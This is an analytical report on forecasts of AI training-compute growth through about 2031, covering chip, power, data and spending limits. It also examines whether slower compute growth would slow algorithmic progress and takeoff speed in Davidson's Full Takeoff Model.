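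Most of the delay comes from investors waiting for earlier projects to finish before placing new orders. If they placed every order on the original schedule, the trillion-dollar cluster would be only 1.8 years late, because it is 1.8 orders of magnitude larger than the starting stock. Developers already do this in part. Anthropic's commitments of nearly $900 billion run far ahead of the results of any system it has deployed.

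The assumed 2.2x growth turned out to be too low. Edelman and Ho based it on OpenAI's compute spending, which they put at about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. But OpenAI's power capacity and compute spending have grown about 3x a year. With rounds of 3x, the same calculation gives a trillion-dollar cluster in early 2029 without longer lead times and in late 2031 with them. Faster growth brings the date forward by three years but doesn't remove the slowdown.

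OpenAI's computing capacity may grow more slowly in 2027. Epoch AI cites forecasts that the company will have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity will grow 2.0–2.4x in 2027, after tripling in both 2024 and 2025. But OpenAI's forecast is too vague to be a good test of the argument.

Construction has also been faster than in some of the post's examples. Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale data centres can take two years or less to build. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 Epoch AI expected it to be running at the start of 2028, about three years after work began. The largest site would still fall short of the past trend of 3.3x growth a year, but the gap could be noise, since errors in the underlying data alone could put that rate between 2.3x and 5.1x.

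### What looked feasible by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030 by estimating the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then. The study covered only technical feasibility and left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

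| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, FLOP (2024 estimate) | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 at one site, 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 across several | Looser |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Looser until about 2028 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Tighter for text |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Little change |

The largest published estimate for an actual training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 400 times as much compute, or 4.3 years of growth at 4x a year. If the run dates from mid-2025, the forecast was still on schedule then, though the size of later runs is mostly secret.

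### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. The 2024 study assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so the total supply would have to be about 100 million.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million chips by the end of 2025. The world's stock roughly tripled that year, which implies sales of about 13 million in 2025. If annual sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027. Even if sales stop growing after 2026, the total will pass 100 million by mid-2028. The total supply of chips is therefore unlikely to prevent such a run by 2030.

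The study expected the number of AI chips to grow 30–100% a year, with two steps in production setting the pace. One is advanced packaging, which joins processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory into a single unit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, was more than doubling its packaging capacity in 2024, to about 34,000 wafers a month, and planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. (A wafer is a silicon disc that factories cut into chips.) The other step is making the memory. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier, projected that demand would grow 60% a year, while an analyst firm expected production to grow 45%.

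These projections have held up reasonably well. Sales of computing power have grown 2.5x a year, and if performance per chip still improves about 1.6x a year, the number of chips has also grown about 1.6x. Some suppliers have grown much faster for short periods. Broadcom's jump in TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 included a 65% rise in the number of chips, according to Epoch AI. Demand has still outrun supply, and the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI.

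A shortage of wafers could be harder to overcome. In 2024, AI chips used so little of TSMC's leading-edge capacity that, according to the study, wafers were unlikely to be the main constraint. The 2 million H100s forecast for that year would have taken about 5% of one production line's capacity. Production of AI chips can therefore grow much faster than total wafer production for a while by displacing chips for phones and computers. One kind of buyer can dominate a process, as Apple did in 2023 when it took about 90% of TSMC's newest. But once AI chips use most of the wafers, their output can grow only as fast as factories expand, and the study projected that leading-edge wafer production would grow 5–20% a year.

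Rough estimates put the slowdown between 2028 and 2030. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) put AI's share of TSMC's leading-edge wafers at 5–10%. If the share was 10% in 2025, and AI's use of wafers grows 1.65x a year while total supply grows 1.15x, the share would reach half in about 2029 or 2030. Another commenter expects factory capacity to become a problem around 2028. The first commenter's median guess is that AI chip production would then grow about 1.3x a year and the chips would improve 1.2x a year, or 1.56x combined. More money wouldn't help quickly, because a factory that takes 4–5 years to plan and build would open around 2031 if planning began at the end of 2026.

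### Power

The 2024 study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would draw about 6 GW. The estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on a cluster requiring 27 MW. The new run would perform 5,000 times as many operations, but more efficient chips would cut the power needed to a quarter, simpler 8-bit arithmetic would halve it, and making the run three times as long would cut it to a third. With all three changes, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's.

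According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. Colossus needed 300 MW in 2025, so at that pace the leading system would need almost 10 GW in 2030. Epoch AI thought single sites might have 1–5 GW by then, so a training run using that much power would need either an exceptionally large site or several sites working together. Developers have shown that they can train across connected sites, but not yet at the scale of the largest runs.

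The study's forecast for total power now looks too low. It estimated that North America had 3 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2023 and forecast about 30 GW by 2030, based largely on electricity companies' plans. By July 2026, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI hopes to have more than 10 GW by the end of 2027, though some of its sites are outside North America.

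Connecting data centres to the grid is slow. At the time of the study, typical waits in the United States were about ten years for a new transmission line, five years for permission to connect a power plant, and up to two years for a large transformer. Developers can avoid some of these waits by generating power on site. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, although gas plants may need new pipelines. Developers can also buy power from an existing plant next to the site, but these plants have usually promised their output to others. Amazon arranged to take 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania site, but two utilities objected and sought to limit it to 300.

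The cost of electricity is a smaller obstacle. By the study's calculation, building and running gas plants for a training run would add about 20% to the cost of its chips, rising to 40% by 2030 as computing gets cheaper faster than it gets more energy-efficient. Even 40% would cause only a one-time reduction of 0.15 OOMs in the computing power that a given budget buys.

### Data and latency

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given amount of compute, there is a best ratio of tokens to parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so at the best ratio r,

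training compute = 6 × tokens² / r

The 2024 study estimates that the indexed web contains 500 trillion tokens of text. With that much data and r = 20, the largest run is about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Nesov argues that r is now much higher because developers have adopted sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Experiments published in January 2025 suggest that very sparse models need about six times as many tokens per parameter as ordinary ones. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter worked best for Llama 3. Multiplying that by six gives r = 240, which cuts the largest run to 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

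Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, which raises the limit 25-fold to 1.6 × 10^29. That is nearly the study's target, but it assumes developers use the whole web, including its worst text. Sparse models also get better results from each operation, so a smaller run may be enough. Developers could use further compute on images, video, artificial data and practice on problems with checkable answers, though Nesov doubted in 2025 that such practice teaches models much new.

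Latency is the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a model and between its chips. It limits the size of a training run because each update to the model has to wait for the previous one. The study's lowest estimate of this limit is about 6,000 times the size of the largest published run, so latency is unlikely to matter before 2030.

### How long a training run can last

Longer training runs have added about 0.15 OOMs a year to training compute. Epoch AI estimates that a run stops being worth extending at about 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2), because a developer that starts a long run early is stuck with older chips and algorithms.

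A simple formula gives the same figure. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a certain date. A run of L years has to start L years earlier, with the technology of that time. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is highest when L = 1/g. Algorithms have improved 3x a year and FLOP per dollar 1.35x, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A run half as long is worth 82% as much, and one twice as long only 74%. Doubling a run from 4.3 to 8.6 months therefore doubles the number of operations but makes the run only about 1.2 times as valuable. Counted in effective compute, the contribution of longer runs fades well before they reach the limit.

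Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs will reach this length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 4–5x a year to about 2.9–3.6x. Developers could partly offset this by using more chips, including chips added during a run. Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit on run length. If algorithms improved 6x a year, the best length would be under six months, and developers would have reason to shorten their runs.

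### Forecasts of the slowdown

Nesov's forecast is the most explicit about money. By his figures, the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55x a year between 2022 and 2026, and their cost grew 2.35x a year. At that pace, a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks developers couldn't afford unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. When budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as FLOP per dollar improves, about 1.4x a year. He expects compute to increase roughly 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4x a year, another increase of that size would take until about 2050. At the commenter's 1.56x a year, it would take until about 2045.

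Later forum posts predict a slightly later or milder slowdown. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* forecasts that training compute will keep rising fairly quickly until 2029–2031, when developers have 5 GW training systems. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a 2031 model will use 11 times as much compute in pretraining, the main phase of learning from text and other data, as a 2028 model. That is growth of about 2.2x a year.

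In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in AI progress. Progress could slow even while compute keeps growing if each increase in compute brings less improvement.

| Forecast | What slows | When |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and Ho | A developer's total compute | Within a few years of 2025 |
| Ord | AI progress | From 2027 |
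| Nesov | The largest training system | 2027–2029 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading developers' compute, when their share stops rising | Within a few years |
| *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* | Training compute | 2029–2031 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | The largest training run | No technical need to slow before 2030 |

The last forecast conflicts with the others less than it seems to. If training compute grows 4x a year from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, and only 2.5x a year after that, it still reaches 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. Even Nesov's forecast of 5 × 10^28 in 2028, followed by growth of 1.4x a year, gives about 10^29 in 2030, half of what the 2024 study considered feasible. So a run of roughly that size by 2030 is compatible with a sharp slowdown beginning two years earlier.

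The main disagreement is about whether AI can earn enough for spending to keep growing several-fold. Epoch AI estimates that once leading developers stop gaining share, capex would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing 4x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of world output. Nesov assumes that AI won't have earned enough by then to justify such spending, and the 2024 study does not address the question. For the present trend to last until 2030, either AI revenue must support such spending or leading developers' share must keep rising.

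These limits together give a rough timetable for the largest training runs. The dates for share and spending also use the earlier estimates of how much further each can grow.

| Change | Likely date | Growth afterwards, OOMs a year | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.65 | 4.5x |
| Runs stop getting longer | about 2027 | 0.5 | 3.2x |
| Leading developers stop gaining share | 2028–2031 | 0.4 | 2.5x |
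| Wafers run short, or spending grows no faster than the economy | 2028–2031 | 0.15–0.2 | 1.4–1.6x |

The last two changes could come in either order. Growth would fall more gradually than the table shows, because the stock of chips keeps growing for a few years after sales level off. If AI revenue surges, spending could keep rising past 2031, but a shortage of wafers could still slow growth for several years until new factories open.

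## Does algorithmic progress slow when compute growth slows?

Effective compute depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so a slowdown in training compute matters much more if it also slows algorithmic progress. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year (0.60 OOMs) and algorithms become 3x as efficient each year (0.48 OOMs), so effective compute grows 1.08 OOMs a year. If growth in training compute halves to 0.30 OOMs a year and algorithms improve as before, effective compute grows 0.78 OOMs a year, which is 28% slower. If algorithmic progress halves too, effective compute grows 50% slower.

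Experiments with new algorithms need chips, so algorithmic progress may well depend on compute. It also depends on people having ideas and writing code, and AI systems are starting to do some of that work.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.1x to 300x a year, according to Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

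The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (cited in Tadepalli, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put scores from many tests on one scale and compared newer models with older ones. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker inferred algorithmic progress from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

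| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly multiple | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7x, often rounded to 3x | 1.8–6.3x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Task length, including later stages of training | 3.5x | 1.9–37x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models | 6x | |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the most efficient algorithms | 9x | 3–40x |
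| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10x | 2–50x |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16–60x | |

The highest figures measure how fast other developers catch up. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's output and reach similar performance with a small fraction of the compute, but only after someone has built the larger model. Takeoff depends on progress at the frontier, so the lower rows matter less here. MIRI's 60x is also less reliable than its 16x, because the 60x is a weighted average that a few outliers can change, while the 16x is a median.

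Even the lower estimates are uncertain. Little data on training compute is public, so researchers often have to fit a trend to only a few models. Some methods also assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. According to Epoch AI, dropping that assumption might lower one paper's estimate of the rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

Another reason for disagreement is that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of over 20,000. Much of the progress that appears to come from new algorithms could therefore come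 from using a few old ones in larger training runs, and that part would slow if training compute grew more slowly.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute close to 90% of the algorithmic gains up to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude, to scale-dependent changes. The remaining gains amount to a factor of about 2.6 over 11 years, or 9% a year. If that were all the progress available at a fixed scale, algorithmic progress would nearly stop once training runs stopped growing.

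That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments covered runs of at most 10^18 FLOP and left out better training data and the later stages of training. Epoch AI points out that AI improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

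The faster algorithms improve, the more it matters whether their progress depends on compute growth. If algorithms improve 10x a year, halving compute growth reduces the growth in effective compute by 19% when algorithmic progress is unaffected, but by 50% when algorithmic progress halves as well.

### A model in which algorithms depend on experiments

Whitfill and colleagues make the strongest version of the link explicit. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and E the compute that developers use for experiments. Their model, which they adapt from the economics of research, is

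rate of increase of A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives its proportional growth rate:

growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to experiments. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles the rate of progress, and if it is less than 1, some of the extra experiments are redundant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling algorithmic efficiency halves the growth that the same experiments produce.

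Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β. If A grows faster than that, new ideas become harder to find more quickly than developers can add experiments, and progress slows until the two are in balance. In the long run,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

where both growth rates are in OOMs a year. If experimental compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x, then λ/β is 0.48/0.60, or about 0.8. Reducing compute growth to 2x a year, half as many OOMs, reduces algorithmic progress to about 1.7x.

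Algorithmic progress takes time to adjust to slower compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this lag because they expect most of the adjustment to happen within months while compute is growing fast. The lag matters more if the slowdown is severe. If compute growth falls suddenly from 4x a year to 1.4x and λ is 1, the equation gives algorithmic progress of 1.8x a year after one year and 1.5x a year after two, eventually approaching 1.3x. If λ is 0.5, progress would still be 1.8x a year after two years. The slowdown would therefore have less effect on a short takeoff that begins just after it.

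### From effective compute to task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the "time horizon" of an AI system. This is the length of task, timed by how long skilled people need, that the system completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. Then

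growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is how much the time horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Their estimate of γ is about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Since γ and λ/β are constants, halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon.

If γ is constant, plotting the time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for models that share the same algorithms. The researchers tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They fitted lines to 30 data points, using the same slope throughout but a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

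The lines levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which made poor use of the largest model's extra compute. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

The fit is good, but the evidence comes from only two model families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models' horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. More importantly, the test concerns only γ. It compares models with the same algorithms, so it can't show whether slower growth in experimental compute would slow the discovery of new algorithms.

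The historical record doesn't settle that question either. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew steadily from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate. But the number of researchers and spending on data also grew, and algorithms might have improved just as fast with fewer experiments.

### The forecast, and what has happened since

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. On this path, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

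AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the slowdown delays it by seven years. The more demanding milestone comes later on either path, so more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown. If growth falls to a fraction 1/k of its old rate, a milestone that was due T years after the slowdown arrives late by

delay = (k − 1) × T

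The published delays are consistent with a slowdown to about a quarter of the old rate (k = 4). At that rate, a milestone originally due 1.3 years into the slowdown arrives four years late, and one due 2.3 years in arrives seven years late.

The researchers call the scenario mainly illustrative. They also tried a version in which extra compute gradually becomes less useful. This version fitted their data slightly better (R² of 0.972) and lengthened the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

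OpenAI's planned computing costs have roughly doubled, from the $350 billion in the headline of the 2025 news report to about $750 billion as of December 2026. A larger total doesn't necessarily mean a gentler slowdown. OpenAI could reach $750 billion by spending $50 billion in 2026, $100 billion in 2027 and $200 billion in each of the next three years, but after 2028 its compute would then grow only as fast as FLOP per dollar, which is about a quarter of the old rate.

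If OpenAI instead reached the same total by raising its spending about 1.57x every year, its compute would grow about 2.1x a year. Growth would then fall to a little over half its old rate, and the four-year delay would shrink to between one and two years. The forecast depends heavily on when OpenAI spends the money, which can't be determined from its totals.

Time horizons have grown faster since 2023. METR's revised figures of January 2026, which Tadepalli uses, give a doubling time of 196 days for 2019–2025 but only 131 days since 2023. For the model to explain this, compute growth, measured in orders of magnitude per year, would have had to rise by half, for example from 3.3x a year to 6x. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3x a year, which means its computing power has grown about 4x a year. Something else probably contributed, such as better data or new methods for training models to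 reason.

The faster trend weakens the case that only compute matters, though it doesn't refute the link. It also makes the forecast delays less likely for nearer milestones, since AI could reach more of them before compute growth slows.

### If researchers also count

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which algorithms depend on both experiments and researchers:

growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of research staff]

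α is the weight on researchers. The paper uses 0.67 for α, 0.95 for λ/β, and staff growth of 1.6x a year. With these values, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The weights are in doubt because the paper gives two-thirds to researchers, citing Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, while a summary of that work gives two-thirds to compute. Swapping the weights changes the result only slightly. If compute has been growing 4x a year, the formula gives a loss of 43% with the larger weight on researchers and 47% with the larger weight on compute. Staff growth matters about as much. Another estimate from Ho and Whitfill is that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3x a year, and using it with the larger weight on researchers lowers the loss from 43% to 39%.

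A plausible range is therefore about 40–50%, compared with 28% if algorithms don't depend on compute at all. The high end is more likely if the same investors pay for chips and salaries, because hiring would then slow as well.

### Could AI researchers replace scarce experiments?

All these figures assume that people do the research. If AI systems could do it too, developers would have far more research labour, and they might need fewer experiments for each discovery because they could choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments.

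How much extra research labour helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however much labour there is.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from how compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The result was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. They then counted experiments relative to the size of each company's training runs, on the grounds that larger models need larger experiments. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labour can't replace experiments at all.

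Both results rest on 27 observations. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second result badly wrong. The ratio also looks wrong, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still described this evidence as inconclusive.

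Even the second result wouldn't fully support the claim that slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress. If experiments have to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, the compute each experiment needs grows more slowly when training runs do. A company whose research and training compute both grow half as fast can then still run the same number of large experiments. Slower compute growth would not make experiments scarcer, even if labour were a poor substitute for them.

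If the elasticity is below 1, its exact value still matters a great deal. With equal weights on compute and labour, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most

2^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Economic models of AI often use values between 0.5 and 0.67, mostly from studies of the wider economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a value equivalent to 0.83 and puts the limit there at about 30x.

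| Elasticity | Greatest increase in research effort | Eventual gain in algorithmic efficiency, OOMs | Years of lost algorithmic progress this offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.61 | 3x | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.83 | 32x | 1.2 | 5.0 |

The last two columns are original calculations that use a λ/β of 0.8 and assume that halving compute growth reduces algorithmic progress by 0.24 OOMs a year. At the low end, unlimited AI labour offsets only about a year of the slowdown, but at the high end it could offset the slowdown for a whole takeoff.

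If AI labour can replace experiments without limit, progress might speed up while compute stays fixed, and slower spending would hardly matter. Tadepalli simulated this possibility by drawing the uncertain inputs at random, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the draws. He doesn't treat this figure as a probability, and his model leaves out experimental compute, the input that matters most here.

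Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a 16-point rise in the index since early 2025. That works out at 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain.

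The 15% threshold is based on algorithms improving 3x a year. If they improve 10x a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research inputs have grown no faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the threshold falls to about 7%. The data therefore can't rule out that AI research is already close to self-sustaining. Below the threshold, AI speeds up research, but lasting growth still depends on more chips and more people.

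Developers are already moving compute towards AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers value the extra labour. Each improvement in AI also seems to bring a larger gain than the last, so the link between compute and algorithmic progress is likely to weaken as AI approaches full automation.

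## How strong is the effect on takeoff speed?

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates spending, chips, algorithms and AI's own help with research together. In the model, takeoff is shorter when full automation needs less compute, but spending growth is only one of several reasons. A simpler calculation using 2026 growth rates can isolate the effect of spending, though it has to leave out automation.

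### How the Full Takeoff Model works

At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines how many tasks AI can automate. It then calculates how much algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending grow before the next step, given the people, money and AI systems working on chips and algorithms.

AI multiplies human effort, so in an example from Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, inputs to chip research quadruple when rising budgets double them and automation doubles them again. After investors "wake up" to AI's value, the share of the world's compute used to run AI researchers working on algorithms rises quickly to about 20%.

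Even if AI workers are plentiful, the equipment needed for chip research and the computing power needed for experiments on algorithms stay scarce. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment could speed up chip research about 100-fold but raise world output only about sixfold.

With Davidson's best guess for every input, takeoff lasts about 12 years without automation and about 5 with it. (The 2023 toy model gave 8 years without automation because it ignores some bottlenecks.) Davidson also gets a ratio of 2.5 from a very short calculation. Let x be the part of the journey still ahead, roughly the share of tasks that AI can't yet do. Without automation, x falls at a constant speed of 1. With automation, the speed is 1/x, because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. Takeoff starts at x = 0.8 and ends at x = 0, so

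time without automation = 0.8

time with automation = 0.8² / 2 = 0.32

and 0.8 / 0.32 = 2.5. Most of the speed-up comes late, since the first half of the distance takes three quarters of the time.

The full simulations speed up similarly. The next table gives median doubling times at different points before full automation. The last column, calculated for this report, adds the two growth rates. It is rough because the medians can come from different simulations.

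| Years before full automation | Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | FLOP per dollar doubles every | Combined growth, OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 2.5 |

In the toy model, using a rising share of the world's chips adds 0.31 OOMs of effective compute a year. Five years before full automation, that is more than progress in algorithms and chips adds combined. One year before, it is about an eighth of what that progress adds. Room for spending to grow therefore matters mainly early in the crossing, and automation reduces its total effect.

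### What 10,000 simulations found

The inputs are too uncertain for one scenario to be very informative, so Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo analysis. In each run, most inputs had an even chance of falling between his best guess and a value that slows takeoff, or between his best guess and a value that speeds it up. He drew the compute requirement instead from the Bio Anchors distribution, which has a median of about 10^36 FLOP.

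Some combinations of inputs implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research. Davidson redrew the other inputs in those runs until they no longer implied this. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 OOMs, because a wide gap would mean that existing AI can already do the easiest tasks.

Davidson then repeated the analysis with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP. Many people found the original median too high. A commenter on his post believed that most AI safety researchers would put the requirement within two orders of magnitude of 10^31 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the two versions of the analysis differ only in the distribution of the requirement.

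| Percentile | All cognitive tasks, 10^36 | All cognitive tasks, 10^31 | Research tasks, 10^36 | Research tasks, 10^31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 9.1 |

Lowering the requirement by 5 OOMs shortens the median takeoff by 1.2 years, or about 40%, and halves the 90th percentile. This removes many of the very long takeoffs but saves only a few months in runs that were already fast.

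The last two columns give the time from 20% to 100% automation of research on chips and algorithms. These takeoffs are longer because, in the model, research is often easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already do 40% or more of research tasks and be speeding up progress. The research takeoff is measured from an earlier point, when AI helps less.

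The lower requirement also matters less for research tasks. The median takeoff shortens by only 14%, and the fastest takeoffs don't get shorter. One possible reason is that with a low requirement, AI reaches the research milestones earlier, when the world has fewer chips to run AI researchers on. Davidson warns that with a requirement below 10^28 FLOP, there might not be enough chips for AI to speed up research much.

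The comparison may understate the effect on long takeoffs, because the figures leave out runs in which AI doesn't reach full automation by 2100. Many of those runs would probably have had slow takeoffs. The excluded runs make up 11% of the 10^36 version, according to the *Monte Carlo analysis* page on the model's website, and fewer than 10% of the 10^31 version.

Changes to the model can matter almost as much as the requirement. The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years, while the summary gives 2.9. This 0.7-year difference is more than half the change Davidson got by lowering the requirement 100,000-fold.

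### Why headroom can't explain the whole difference

The less effective compute full automation requires, the smaller the gap can be between that requirement and the compute needed for AI to do 20% of tasks. In 2023 Davidson thought that even 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, about 300 times the largest run at the time, wouldn't be enough for AI to do 20% of tasks. The gap must then be under 9 OOMs if full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, and under 4 if it takes 10^31. If takeoff time is proportional to the gap, a fall in the median gap from 3.3 to 1.9 OOMs would account for the entire drop in takeoff time from 2.9 years to 1.7, with no change in how fast effective compute grows.

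Davidson also assumed a correlation between low requirements and fast growth in AI investment, reasoning that investment can grow faster from a lower base. This is part of the reason that, within either version, runs with low requirements tend to have fast takeoffs. It probably explains less of the difference between the two versions, if investment growth has the same overall distribution in both. Davidson suspects he made the correlations too strong.

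The model's wake-up has the opposite effect because its timing depends on AI progress, not the date. In the 10^36 version, the median date for the wake-up is 1.7 years before that for 20% automation. At 0.31 OOMs a year, the share of chips in the largest run would rise by about 0.5 OOMs in that time. A harder target delays both the wake-up and the crossing, so much of the surge still happens at the same stage of AI progress. The claim about spending holds only if the surge is tied more closely to the date than it is in the model, and the early surge in capex suggests that this is the case.

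In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson writes that giving the largest training run a larger fraction of the world's chips "plays a central role" in takeoffs of less than a year. There is less room for this now. If only 0.4 OOMs of headroom remain when a crossing begins in 2028, as estimated earlier, increasing that fraction covers less than half of even a 1-OOM gap.

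Isolating the effect would require two sets of simulations. Both would vary the compute requirement while keeping the gap and the investment growth settings fixed, but the second would also freeze the largest training run's share of chips. Any difference in takeoff speed that remained in the second set would come from something else, such as having more chips to run AI researchers on in later years. The part of the difference that disappeared would be the effect of headroom.

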